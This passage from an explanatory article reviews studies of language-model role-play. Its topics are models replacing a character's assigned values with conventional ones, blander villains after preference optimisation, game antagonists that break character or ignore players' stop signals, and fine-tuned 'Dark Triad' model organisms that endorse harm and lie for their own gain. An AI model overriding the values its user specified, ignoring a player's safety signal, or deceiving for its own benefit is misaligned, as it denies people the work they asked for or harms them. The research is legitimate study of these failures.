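| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 23% | 28% | 18% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 8% | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 12% | 22% | 27% | 51% |
| GLM-4-32B | 34% | 13% | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| GLM-4.6 | 32% | 10% | 27% | 31% | 42% |
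| Qwen3-30B | 23% | 15% | 33% | 29% | 38% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23% | 15% | 37% | 25% | 38% |
| Qwen-Plus | 23% | 14% | 33% | 29% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22% | 13% | 29% | 37% | 35% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6% | 21% | 66% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-5.1 | 11% | 14% | 45% | 15% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19% | 4% | 29% | 48% | 23% |
| Grok 3 | 13% | 9% | 59% | 19% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11% | 5% | 51% | 33% | 16% |
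| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 3% | 69% | 19% | 13% |

Twelve of the 17 models followed the conventional values more often than the assigned one. The four shares add up to 85% for GPT-5.1 and 94% for GLM-4-32B, so by the formula their ratios should be about 29% and 50%.

The difficulty of the dilemma made almost no difference. Newer models did not do better, and the ratio fell from 59% for GPT-4.1 to 25% for GPT-5.1, and from 51% for DeepSeek-V3 to 23% for V3.2. Since newer models are generally better at following complicated instructions, post-training is a more likely cause than a failure to understand the assigned value. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

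Lai and colleagues also report that models stick to conventional values most in technical and official roles and least in caring and family roles. This holds for the two small models they examined most closely, but not for GPT-4.1, which took the character's side least often in caring roles (46%) and most often in sport (70%).

The scores probably overstate the failure. The prompt calls the personal value the character's "core" value, but it also lists conventional values and doesn't specify which should take priority. A model that picks the conventional option has therefore applied its own priorities, as the judges tested by Pan and colleagues did. Sera's case doesn't leave the priority open. The conventional choice was also always option A, so any habit of picking the first option lowers the ratio. Some assigned values are selfish, and models play selfish characters less faithfully than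 decent ones. Small differences between models mean little, since four judges scoring the same answers produced ratios from 9% to 13%.

### Training a model to follow the assigned value

To address this, Lai and colleagues trained two small models on dilemmas of the same kind. Another model wrote the training answers, and a judge checked them. For supervised fine-tuning, they used only answers that favoured the assigned value, and for preference optimisation, they paired such answers with conventional ones. The table shows the range of the decision bias ratio across eight role categories.

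| Model | Before training | Told to think step by step | Fine-tuning | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6–15% | 6–15% | 80–89% | 71–82% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9–24% | 10–27% | 55–71% | 52–74% |

Training clearly changed the choices, but asking for more reasoning hardly did. Scores on four general tests fell by at most 3.3 points. After fine-tuning, the community leader chose option B, though she still said in her explanation that it was essential to balance individual rights with the community's wellbeing.

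What the models learned is less clear. Option B was the choice in every answer they imitated, so they may have learned just to choose B, or to choose whatever is unconventional. Shuffling the options would test the first possibility, and adding characters whose values lead to the conventional choice would test the second. A model that had only learned to be unconventional might have Sera break the first Maren rule by burning the letters even when they could save her daughter's life.

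### Unable or unwilling

A model that gives the wrong verdict may be unable to identify what the assigned value requires, or it may identify this and not comply. To separate the two, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained three models toward one end of a cultural scale, such as individualism versus collectivism, and then told them to answer from the other end. The models followed this instruction less as training went on. In most failures, they also could not pick out which of two answers expressed the opposing value.

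Dierking and colleagues then gave Llama-3.1 a little extra training, only in recognising which answer fitted which value. The rates at which it recognised the fitting answer and obeyed instructions to follow a given value both rose from near zero to over 90%, while it largely kept its default. The recognition and obedience prompts were worded similarly, which may explain part of the recovery. The original training was also far more one-sided than a commercial model's, so the experiment doesn't show that current assistants have lost this ability.

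It does suggest a quick check. Before asking for Sera's speech, a user can show the model the first two answers in the table above and ask which follows from the rules. A model that picks the right answer may still write the other one in the speech. A preference for particular roles could be the cause, since *RoleConflictBench* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that models' decisions depended mainly on which social roles they preferred and much less on the details of the situation. A model might favour Sera's role as a mother over her role as a widow, whatever the Maren believe.

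### When the character rebels

The version of Sera who breaks her promise openly is not a case of substitution, because the reader still learns what the code requires and the consequences of breaking it. Stories have long relied on such characters. Antigone buries her brother against the king's decree, and the play would be weaker if the decree turned out to allow sisters to do so.

Whether Sera's rebellion is acceptable depends on the request. If someone asked what the Maren would require, a story in which Sera simply defies them doesn't answer the question. If a novelist specified an obedient Sera, the model has written the wrong character. If the prompt left her choice open, rebellion is a legitimate way to tell the story, although the novelist may have wanted to make that decision.

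A tester can't tell from one story whether the model made Sera rebel for dramatic effect or because of its default values. The tester could request twenty versions, then swap rules 2 and 3 and request twenty more. Under the swapped rules, Sera ought to hand over the letters, so rebelling would mean burning them in secret. If she rebels often under the first code and never under the second, the model is using the plot to substitute its default values for the code. No published study seems to have made this comparison. RoleCDE's categories can't detect this substitution, because open rebellion and an invented exception would both usually count as alignment-compromise.

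A user who wants the code kept can ask for the verdict separately from the scene:

> Apply these three rules. Each outranks those below it, however much is at stake, and there are no other exceptions. First state what the rules require of Sera and which rule decides it. If the rules do not settle the case, say so. Then write the scene. Sera obeys the rules, though she may hate doing it.

Nobody has tested this wording. Its last sentence lets Sera grieve over the letters, or even curse her husband for asking, as long as she burns them.

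## Playing villains and egoists

The Maren rules are odd, but a reader can respect Sera for keeping them. Novels and games also need characters whose values nobody should respect, such as a guardian who robs his niece. To play him faithfully, a model has to be selfish on purpose, and post-training teaches nearly the opposite. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse models play characters as those characters become less moral.

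### The Moral RolePlay benchmark

The Moral RolePlay benchmark takes its characters from CoSER, a collection of scenes from well-known novels. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave each character several traits from a list of 77 and one of four moral levels. Level 1 is for moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*, and level 2 is for good people with flaws. Level 3 egoists put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm. Level 4 villains, such as the boy king Joffrey Baratheon, set out to hurt people. The test uses 800 characters from 325 scenes, with 200 at each level.

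The prompt tells the model that it is "an expert actor" who will now portray the named character, and that all its output must keep to the character's persona and tone. The character's profile and the scene follow. Yi and colleagues framed the task as acting so that they could tell poor playing apart from refusal. A model judge then lists every point where the performance contradicts the profile and deducts 1 to 5 points for each, depending on how serious it is. The character's score is

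*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*Dm* + 0.15*T*

Here *D* is the sum of all deductions, *Dm* is the largest single deduction, and *T* is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term is a small bonus for longer parts, which give the model more chances to slip.

### Scheming replaced by shouting

One scene shows what the judge penalises. Maeve, a manipulative and deceitful fairy queen in a fantasy novel, wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid and calculating king. In the novel, she tries to seduce him by taking the shapes of other women, and he turns her down. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning switched on, instead wrote a shouting match in which Maeve called Erawan an "arrogant fool" and he threatened to send her back "in pieces".

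The judge deducted 5 points because Maeve cheaply gave away the location of a key, and 3 for her snarling and rage. Erawan lost 4 points for revealing family history and 4 for physical aggression. If Maeve had eight turns, her score would be

*S* = 5 − 0.5 × 8 − 0.1 × 5 + 0.15 × 8 = 1.7

GLM-4.6, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote the same scene as a tense battle of wits. The judge deducted only 4 points from each character, so its version of Maeve would score 3.8 with eight turns.

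The Opus version is a caricature that keeps the characters' hostility but drops their cunning. A Maeve who snarls at Erawan gives him good reason to keep the door shut. A casual reader might not mind, since shouting and threats are easy to recognise as villainy. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than generic aggression, but they did not test this. The largest deduction is also debatable, because a clever liar might offer a true secret as bait.

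### The fall comes at egoists

| Level | Characters | Mean score | Change from the previous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons | 3.21 | |
| 2 | Flawed but good | 3.14 | −0.07 |
| 3 | Egoists | 2.71 | −0.43 |
| 4 | Villains | 2.62 | −0.09 |

Nearly three quarters of the drop in scores comes between flawed but good characters and egoists. Scores fall only slightly further between egoists and villains. Qwen3-Max with reasoning on scored even lower for egoists (2.18) than for villains (2.33).

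Scores fall modestly overall, by 0.59 from paragons to villains. A one-point deduction lowers the score by 0.5, so the gap amounts to little more than one additional minor error per character.

Egoists may be so hard to play because many of them are manipulative. Tables in the preprint of *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which the published version leaves out, list only 6 of the flawed good characters as manipulative, compared with 135 egoists and 154 villains. They list none of the flawed good characters as cruel, compared with 41 egoists and 181 villains. Scores drop between the flawed good characters and the egoists, where manipulation becomes common, but hardly change between the egoists and the villains, where cruelty becomes common.

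The preprint's list of the most heavily penalised traits among villains starts with hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52). Yi and colleagues take this as evidence for their explanation, since safety training teaches models to be honest and helpful. But another table in the preprint shows a higher penalty for loyal villains (3.74), though there were only 23 of them, and even loyal paragons (3.43) had a higher penalty than cruel villains (3.33). This counts against the explanation, because no developer trains a model to avoid loyalty. Each character has several traits, so these averages can't show which one caused the penalty.

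The penalties for individual villains also give mixed support to the idea that models play open aggression better than scheming. Roger of Conté, an ambitious and deceitful schemer in a children's fantasy, had one of the highest penalties, 3.84, while Francis Begbie, the violent bully in *Trainspotting*, had a penalty of only 1.29. But John Beecham, the murderer in *The Alienist*, had the highest penalty of all, 3.88, and his listed traits include violence and paranoia but not deceit.

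### Reasoning and the ranking of models

Yi and colleagues ranked 18 models and settings on villain roles alone. GLM-4.6 came first with a score of 2.96. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tenth and Claude Opus 4.1 sixteenth, although both ranked near the top of Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. The researchers conclude that villains are disproportionately hard for models with strong safety training. Their figures for seven models, run with and without reasoning, only weakly support this.

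| Model | Paragons | Villains | Fall | Villains, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.39 | 2.80 | 0.59 | 2.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.32 | 2.71 | 0.61 | 2.82 |
| GLM-4.5 | 3.15 | 2.69 | 0.46 | 2.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.20 | 2.56 | 0.64 | 2.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.23 | 2.48 | 0.75 | 2.53 |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.19 | 2.48 | 0.71 | 2.33 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.15 | 2.43 | 0.72 | 2.50 |

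Claude Opus 4.1 fell furthest without reasoning, but Grok 4 Fast and Qwen3-Max fell almost as far, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in the middle. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max ranked lowest in the full ranking, and the paper does not describe either as especially safety-trained.

Reasoning did not help on average. The mean villain score was 2.59 without it and 2.57 with it. Three of the seven models improved and four got worse. Changing the prompt from "You are playing the role of" to "You are the character of" made no real difference either.

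### One model before and after preference optimisation

A ranking of different companies' models can't show what causes the deficit, because the models differ in much more than safety training. A better test compares one model at successive stages of its training. *Too Good to be Bad* doesn't make this comparison, but *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) does.

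They wrote detailed profiles for 211 characters, about half from well-known films and series and half invented. GPT-4o classed 106 as moral and 105 as immoral. In scenes with three characters, all five models tested scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower, on a scale up to 100, when at least two of the characters were immoral. It made little difference whether the characters were famous or invented, or whether their profiles were written as forms or prose.

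The researchers then ran the same test on OLMo 3.1, an open 32-billion-parameter model, at three stages of post-training. A judge scored fidelity to the profiles separately from story quality.

| Stage | Fidelity, mostly moral cast | Fidelity, mostly immoral cast | Story quality, mostly immoral cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 15.88 | 13.44 | 26.66 |
| After preference optimisation | 16.67 | 7.01 | 39.95 |
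| After training on checkable tasks such as mathematics | 15.24 | 7.58 | 42.72 |

Preference optimisation nearly halved fidelity to immoral characters, while fidelity to moral ones rose slightly. Yet the quality of the stories with immoral casts improved greatly. This is the strongest evidence that post-training causes part of the deficit, because the difficulty of writing immoral characters would not explain why a model that had become better at storytelling became so much worse at playing them.

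This doesn't prove that safety training in particular is responsible, because preference optimisation also rewards helpful, agreeable and well-written answers. A developer could find out which part matters by repeating the step without the safety examples, but neither team did. The large drop for egoists is a reason to suspect the rest of the training too. A miser who refuses his brother a loan isn't dangerous, but he is unhelpful, and an assistant is trained above all to help.

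Some of the deficit was there before preference optimisation. Averaged over the judge's three scores, the gap between moral and immoral casts was 4.53 after fine-tuning and grew to 7.63 after preference optimisation. The earlier gap may also come partly from training, because fine-tuning teaches a model to sound like an assistant. Testing the model before any post-training would help to settle this.

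Post-training may also make all fiction blander. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four successive versions of an OLMo model, the first from before post-training, continue published stories. As post-training went on, the continuations had less conflict and surprise, more neutral emotion, and more even steps between topics. The stories were not specifically about villains, but a model that has learned to avoid conflict will probably write a weak antagonist, even if nobody trained it to avoid wickedness.

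### Other explanations for the deficit

Manipulation could be hard to write however a model is trained. Maeve has to say one thing while wanting another, keep track of what Erawan knows, and conceal the manipulation for a whole scene. The OLMo result shows that this difficulty can't explain the whole gap, but it could explain much of the gap that existed before preference optimisation.

Jun and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of a character's morals by rewriting moral profiles as immoral ones of the same length and style. Qwen3-235B's score fell from 38.06 to 15.89. Rewriting immoral characters as moral ones raised it by only 3.47. The rewritten villains scored far below the original villains, who averaged 29.66, so the rewriting itself must have lowered the score. The characters' new cruelty may have clashed with their unchanged biographies. The 3.47-point gain is probably a better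 estimate of the effect of morals alone, and it is about two fifths of the gap between the original moral and immoral characters.

Villains are also rare, making up only 2.6% of the characters in the full Moral RolePlay collection. In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on role-play dialogues and raised the villains' share of them from zero to half. As the share rose, the model's command of its characters' knowledge and style improved steadily, but its scores for avoiding offence and bias got worse. Rarity can't explain why models play egoists almost as badly as villains, because egoists make up 27.5% of the collection, more than the paragons at 23.6%. Novels evidently contain plenty of selfish people to learn from, although post-training examples may not.

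The judge might give villains lower scores because of what they say, however well they are played. Jun and colleagues had people score a sample of the performances, and the moral characters again scored higher, for example 3.63 to 3.39 out of 5 for Mistral Small. Only one person rated each performance. Jun and colleagues also found that a method for strengthening a character's immoral traits raised the judge's fidelity scores, which would not have happened if the judge simply favored nice characters. A judge could still miss a well-hidden deception and mark a charming liar down for being charming. Neither study tested for that.

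The length bonus in the Moral RolePlay formula is a more serious problem. Four extra turns add 0.6 to a score, as much as the gap between paragons and villains. If villains tend to take fewer turns, they score lower for that reason alone, and Yi and colleagues do not report the number of turns at each level. Their trait penalties give some reason for concern. They averaged 3.41 for negative traits and 3.16 for positive ones, a difference of 0.25, while the two lower moral levels scored about 0.5 below the two upper ones. If penalties and scores use the same units, something other than the penalized mistakes accounts for part of the gap.

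Some adjustment for length is sensible. CoSER's own test includes one, and *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) reports that removing it made the scores agree less well with human judgments. The deficit also appeared when Jun and colleagues ran every scene for 18 turns. The length bonus may therefore exaggerate the fall in Moral RolePlay, but it is unlikely to have caused it.

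Jun and colleagues also found a deficit of 0.20 to 0.35 points on PersonaGym, a five-point test that uses single answers and so avoids the question of length. This evidence is weaker than it looks because toxicity control is one of PersonaGym's five criteria, so a model can lose points for playing a villain faithfully.

### Evidence from 2026 models

The models in the villain ranking date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published Moral RolePlay scores for the leading models of late 2026. Two studies from autumn 2026 cover related abilities.

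*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, October 2026) tested models playing the antagonist of a game. The instructions told the model to stay menacing and in character, match the intensity to the genre, and respect a player's signals to stop or ease off. A simulated player then put pressure on these rules for up to eight turns. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73% of conversations. Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B had the opposite fault, overriding the player's safety signals in 58% and 62% of conversations.

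These rates are much higher than a designer should expect in ordinary play, because the method searches for situations that cause failures. Claude broke character most often when players stepped outside the story or used the game's controls, and some of those breaks may have been reasonable. Of the three models, only Gemma 4 dates from 2026.

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, studied how models explain other people's behaviour. They described a doctor who reports a colleague for billing an insurer for treatment the colleague never gave. Four recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rated the doctor as less selfish and less eager to harm the colleague than people did.

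The difference was clearer in free-text answers. In a similar story, an insurance employee named Stephan learns that his colleagues have misled customers. Depending on what Stephan did next, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people wrote that he wanted to harm, embarrass or get back at his colleagues. Gemma 4 12B gave such a motive in at most 1% of its answers. Adding one sentence that gave Stephan a grudge raised the model's figure to between 55% and 93%, while adding a sentence about moving an armchair left it at 7% or less.

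The models' charitable readings are not necessarily mistakes, since people may be too suspicious of whistleblowers. But they suggest that a model will supply a decent motive when the writer leaves the motive open. Wu and Shi also measured Gemma's internal activity and found no sign that the model represented malice and then suppressed it. Apparently, it did not represent malice until the story supplied a reason. The connection to playing villains is an inference, because explaining a motive is different from playing a character.

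### Writing an antagonist

A writer can use that result by giving the antagonist a grievance rather than a label such as "evil" or "psychopath". Telling the model to stay in character helps much less. When Jun and colleagues tried that instruction on Qwen3-8B, the score for immoral casts rose from 18.88 to 19.70, and the score for moral casts fell from 24.88 to 23.33.

A general statement of the villain's aims isn't enough either. Every profile in that study already had fields for goals and morality, and performance fell most steeply when those fields were immoral. The one for Sherlock Holmes's enemy Moriarty, for example, lists a criminal empire, wealth and the elimination of rivals as his goals, which leaves the model to work out what he wants from a particular conversation. A writer can do that part of the work in advance. Take an invented egoist, Pike, who has gambled away his niece's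 inheritance:

> Write Pike's side of a scene in a novel. He has managed his niece Clara's money since her father died, and he has lost most of it at cards. On Friday she turns twenty-one and can ask to see the accounts. Tonight he wants her to sign a paper that leaves him in charge for five more years. She must not learn about the losses, or why he is in a hurry. He plans to talk about her father, seem tired of the whole business, and let her persuade him to carry on. He believes she owes him this because he gave up a career to raise her, and he is sure he can win the money back. He is fond of her, but not enough to tell her the truth. He does not shout, threaten, confess or explain himself. If she hesitates, he tries another way to get her signature. End the scene before anyone finds him out.

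The list of things Clara must not learn addresses the fault for which Maeve lost the most points, and the ban on shouting and threats addresses the other. Selfish people seldom think of themselves as selfish, so the brief has Pike believe that Clara owes him. Without that belief, the model may explain his conduct with a kinder motive, such as wanting to protect Clara from worry. The brief also sets out the plan, because asking models to reason for themselves did not improve their villains. No experiment has tested these instructions together.

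The writer can check the result by listing what Clara knows at the end of the scene. If Pike has hinted at the losses or urged her to see a lawyer, the model has replaced his selfishness with its own honesty. The writer can also request the same scene with an honest guardian who has lost nothing, for comparison. Pike may sound just as kind as the honest man, but he should steer every exchange toward the signature.

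People who run an open-weight model themselves have another option. Jun and colleagues had the model calculate its next word twice, once with the full profile and once with a version that left out the immoral parts, and then exaggerated the difference:

adjusted score = full + *α*(full − sanitised)

Here "full" and "sanitised" are the scores a possible next word gets under each profile, and *α* sets the strength of the adjustment. With *α* at 1, fidelity for mostly immoral casts rose from 6.39 to 14.38 for Qwen3-8B and from 15.78 to 24.38 for Mistral Small. Fidelity for mostly moral casts rose for Qwen3-8B and fell slightly for Mistral Small. The method roughly doubles the computation and requires access to the model's word probabilities.

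A game needs one more instruction, because the player talks to the villain directly. The designer should choose an unmistakable stop signal, such as a typed command, and tell the model to leave the role when the player uses it. The model should also be told that a hero begging for mercy within the story is not that signal. Otherwise a model may drop the role at the first plea, or keep menacing a player who really wants to stop.

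## Simulating dark personality traits

In fictional scenes, models tend to make villains clumsier or kinder than the writer wanted. But psychologists who give models questionnaires and moral dilemmas have found that a model told to be amoral gives more extreme answers than people do. They usually study four "dark" traits that ordinary people have in varying degrees. *AI Psychometrics* defines them as manipulating others (Machiavellianism), excessive self-love (narcissism), lack of empathy (psychopathy) and pleasure in hurting people (sadism).

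### Four vices, one character

In a 2026 study in *Ethics & Behavior*, Nuermaimaiti Wubuli and colleagues compared the moral judgments of 404 people in China with 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek. The study covered the four dark traits and three "light" ones: Kantianism (treating people as ends in themselves), humanism (valuing each person's dignity) and faith in humanity. The researchers told the models to be, for example, highly Machiavellian or deeply humane, and gave them the same dilemmas as the people.

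One of the psychologists who devised the scale for the light traits describes the results in a Beautiful Minds essay, *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*. Sensitivity to moral norms was lower in people with darker traits and higher in people with lighter traits. The models reproduced this pattern, but their dark characters' sensitivity fell close to zero, with a uniformity that the essay says no real person shows.

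The models also gave nearly the same results for all four dark traits, and the light traits barely differed from one another, even though the prompt explained how the traits differ. Among human participants, Machiavellianism and sadism in particular were associated with lower sensitivity to norms, and people with more faith in humanity were more inclined to act. Wubuli and colleagues conclude that the models have "only a preliminary simulation capacity", but they would still use one to guess the direction of an effect before collecting real data.

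### The CNI model

This study uses "sensitivity to norms" in a precise sense. In a traditional dilemma, someone who agrees to kill one person to save five may be weighing the consequences, may care little about the rule against killing, or may tend to say yes to any proposed action. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* explains that Gawronski and colleagues devised the CNI model to separate these possibilities, although other researchers have since debated its limits.

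The method requires several versions of each dilemma. In an invented example, you find a colleague's private letters, which a norm forbids you to read. Reading them would prevent a poisoning in one version and only reveal who broke a window in another. In two further versions, a friend is about to read the letters, and the same norm requires you to stop him.

The model treats each answer as the result of up to three steps:

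1. With probability *C*, the consequences decide, and the person acts if the benefits exceed the costs.
2. If the consequences do not decide, the norm decides with probability *N*.
3. If neither decides, the person does nothing with probability *I* and acts with probability 1 − *I*.

Reading the letters to prevent a poisoning is a forbidden act whose benefits exceed its costs. A person can arrive at it in two ways. Either the consequences decide, or neither the consequences nor the norm decides and the person happens to favour action:

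probability of acting = *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)

Suppose *C* is 0.2 and *I* is 0.5. If *N* is 0.5, the probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4. If *N* is 0, it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.6. The same three steps give the probabilities for the other versions.

| What you would do | Norm | Benefits exceed costs? | *N* = 0.5 | *N* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the letters to prevent a poisoning | Forbids it | Yes | 0.4 | 0.6 |
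| Read them to learn who broke a window | Forbids it | No | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Stop a friend who wants to know about the window | Requires it | Yes | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Stop a friend who would prevent the poisoning | Requires it | No | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In the last column, the forbidden and required acts are equally likely. An *N* of 0 therefore means that a person is indifferent to whether a rule forbids an act or demands it, not that they are drawn to wrongdoing. A strict utilitarian could also have an *N* of 0, with a *C* close to 1.

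The model also has no parameter for self-interest, because *C* covers the benefits and costs to everyone. A Machiavellian who reads the letters for blackmail and a sadist who reads them to humiliate their owner would give the same answer. This may explain part of why the simulated traits looked so similar, but not all of it, since the same dilemmas did reveal some differences among people.

The pattern is not settled even in people. *Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths* reports that Gawronski and colleagues ran two studies of psychopathy in Western participants. People high and low in psychopathy differed only in *N* in the first study, but in all three parameters in the second. A model that lowers only *N* may therefore be copying just part of the human pattern.

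### Personas that turned the norm upside down

*When AI “possesses” personality* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study in *Acta Psychologica Sinica*, found an even stronger effect in one model and none in another. The researchers gave GPT-4 and ERNIE 4.0, from the Chinese company Baidu, personas built from four good traits or four evil ones. The evil traits were roughly cruelty, dishonesty, slander and disloyalty. Each trait could be high or low, and the "evil" sample appears to include every combination. The researchers compared 4,832 observations from the models with data from 370 people.

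| Sample | Sensitivity to consequences | Sensitivity to norms | Utilitarian tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, good personas | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4, evil personas | 0.20 | −0.21 | 0.71 |
| ERNIE 4.0, good personas | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| ERNIE 4.0, evil personas | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.68 |

The average scores fit a simple measure in which sensitivity to norms is the rate of acting when a norm requires the act minus the rate when a norm forbids it. They are not the *C* and *N* of the more complex CNI model, which are probabilities and can't be negative. If the scores were calculated this way, GPT-4's evil personas did forbidden things 21 percentage points more often than required ones, while the people, on average, did required things more often.

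This suggests another way to read the result from Wubuli and colleagues. *N* cannot go below zero in the CNI model, so a persona that broke rules on principle would get an estimate at or near zero, as would one that ignored them. The dark personas of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek may therefore have been either indifferent or hostile to norms. How often they chose to act in each version of the dilemmas would distinguish these two explanations.

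In ERNIE, by contrast, personas changed the model's self-descriptions but had almost no effect on its decisions. When told to be cruel, it averaged 4.94 out of 5 on the cruelty questionnaire, compared with 1.86 without a persona. Yet its evil personas judged the dilemmas almost exactly as its good ones did. A tester who relied on the questionnaire alone would have wrongly concluded that the simulation had succeeded.

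Other models also differ in how they respond to moral instructions. Roth (2026), in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*, quotes the abstract of a study by Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim that used the trolley problem and similar cases. GPT-4 mostly ignored an instruction to decide by duties rather than outcomes, while o3-mini followed it faithfully but did not balance the two when told to. None of these instructions involved a dark persona, so the rigidity that Wubuli and colleagues saw may partly reflect how some models apply any moral instruction.

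### More evil than any participant

The models may overshoot because their personas are far more extreme than real people. In the study by Jiao and colleagues, 370 people rated their own cruelty at an average of 1.61 out of 5 (standard deviation 0.57). GPT-4's high-cruelty personas averaged 4.93, almost six standard deviations higher. People probably understate their cruelty, but not by enough to close that gap.

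This also makes it unfair to compare some correlations. Among GPT-4's good personas, conscientiousness and integrity correlated with sensitivity to norms at 0.63, compared with 0.19 among people. A correlation is bound to look stronger among personas that are all at one end of the scale or the other than among people, most of whom are somewhere in between.

Simulated people are also too consistent. In *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 play real people with known personality profiles. Its answers to related questions agreed more closely than the people's own answers did. A real Machiavellian may flatter his boss and be honest with his brother, but a model given only the label has no basis for making that exception.

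A fairer test would match the personas to the participants. Researchers could give a model one participant's trait scores, have it judge the dilemmas as that person, and compare its verdicts with the participant's. If *N* stayed close to zero for a persona only slightly more Machiavellian than average, the extreme result would have to come from the model. The dilemmas should also be new. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and found that human and model ratings became significantly less similar, although the size of the drop varied between models.

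Matching the level would not necessarily separate the traits. With no persona, GPT-4 rated its cruelty at 1.03. Personas meant to be low in cruelty averaged 2.99, presumably because most of them were high in some other vice. Vices also tend to go together in people, but how strongly depends on the pair. In the human sample, cruelty and disloyalty correlated at 0.57, while dishonesty and slander correlated at only 0.09.

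### What models answer without a dark persona

The overshoot would be less surprising if models already gave dark answers by default. *Lighting the Dark Side of the Model* (Kratzke, Beuter and Janneck, June 2026) provides a baseline, with more than 540,000 answers from 12 models to the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The models answered as a plain "human" and as 16 other personas that differed in gender, age or religion, none of which was meant to be dark. Each model answered each item 100 times per persona.

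| Persona | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people (earlier samples, 998 in all) | 3.20 | 2.83 | 2.16 |
| "Human" | 2.81 | 3.13 | 2.26 |
| Man | 2.89 | 3.15 | 2.42 |
| Woman | 2.68 | 3.16 | 2.26 |
| Pensioner aged 72 | 2.56 | 2.80 | 1.70 |
| Atheist or agnostic | 2.60 | 2.97 | 2.20 |
| Christian | 1.96 | 2.83 | 1.65 |
| Sikh | 1.70 | 2.77 | 1.60 |

The plain "human" was somewhat less Machiavellian than real people, slightly more narcissistic, and about as psychopathic, so the near-zero sensitivity to norms must come mainly from the dark persona.

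Religion had by far the strongest effect. Of 21 comparisons between a religious or atheist persona and the plain "human", 18 showed at least a small difference, all from the six religions, and in each the persona was less dark. The prompt described a "religious person" brought up in the faith, and the models seem to have responded with a general idea of piety. This looks like a flattering version of the caricature that dark labels produce, but the study didn't include real believers for comparison, so we can't tell how much the models exaggerated.

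The same models understated the differences between men and women. In human studies, men score higher than women on all three traits, most clearly on psychopathy. The simulated men were only slightly more psychopathic than the simulated women, and no more narcissistic. Because models can exaggerate the effect of one label and nearly erase that of another, a researcher needs human data for each trait and group.

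Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't produce a varied population. Mistral Medium gave its most common answer 93% of the time on average, and even the least consistent model, EuroLLM, did so 57% of the time. Having models explain their answers made a negligible difference overall.

### Changing the model instead of the prompt

Prompting a model for a personality trait is easy, but *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) found that personality prompts also changed how safe and capable models were. It suggests that more capable models may respond more strongly to these prompts because "smarter models are better actors". If so, more capable models may also be more likely to exaggerate a trait, unless they are also better at judging how far it should go.

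Researchers have also tried to train dark traits into models. For *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (March 2026), Lulla, Collins and colleagues fine-tuned seven models toward one dark trait, toward all three, or in the opposite direction. They wanted controlled examples of bad behaviour for safety researchers to study. They also tested 318 people for comparison.

The effects went well beyond the training material. Models trained toward all three traits endorsed harmful acts more often, both in dilemmas where the harm served a greater good (72%, up from 50%) and in dilemmas where it was wrong by any ordinary standard (44%, up from 22%). They also told more lies for their own gain. But training did not separate the traits much better than prompting had. The table shows scores on a questionnaire that shared no items with the training.

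| Trained toward | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |

The models scored highest on Machiavellianism whichever trait they were trained toward, partly because they already scored highest on it before training. But the models trained toward Machiavellianism also scored higher on psychopathy than the models trained toward psychopathy did.

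Lulla and colleagues argue that the trained models mirror human profiles, and some of their results support this. The narcissistic models told the most selfish lies, and in the human sample such lies helped predict narcissism. The human evidence is weak, though, because the statistical model behind it predicted narcissism in new participants worse than a simple average would have.

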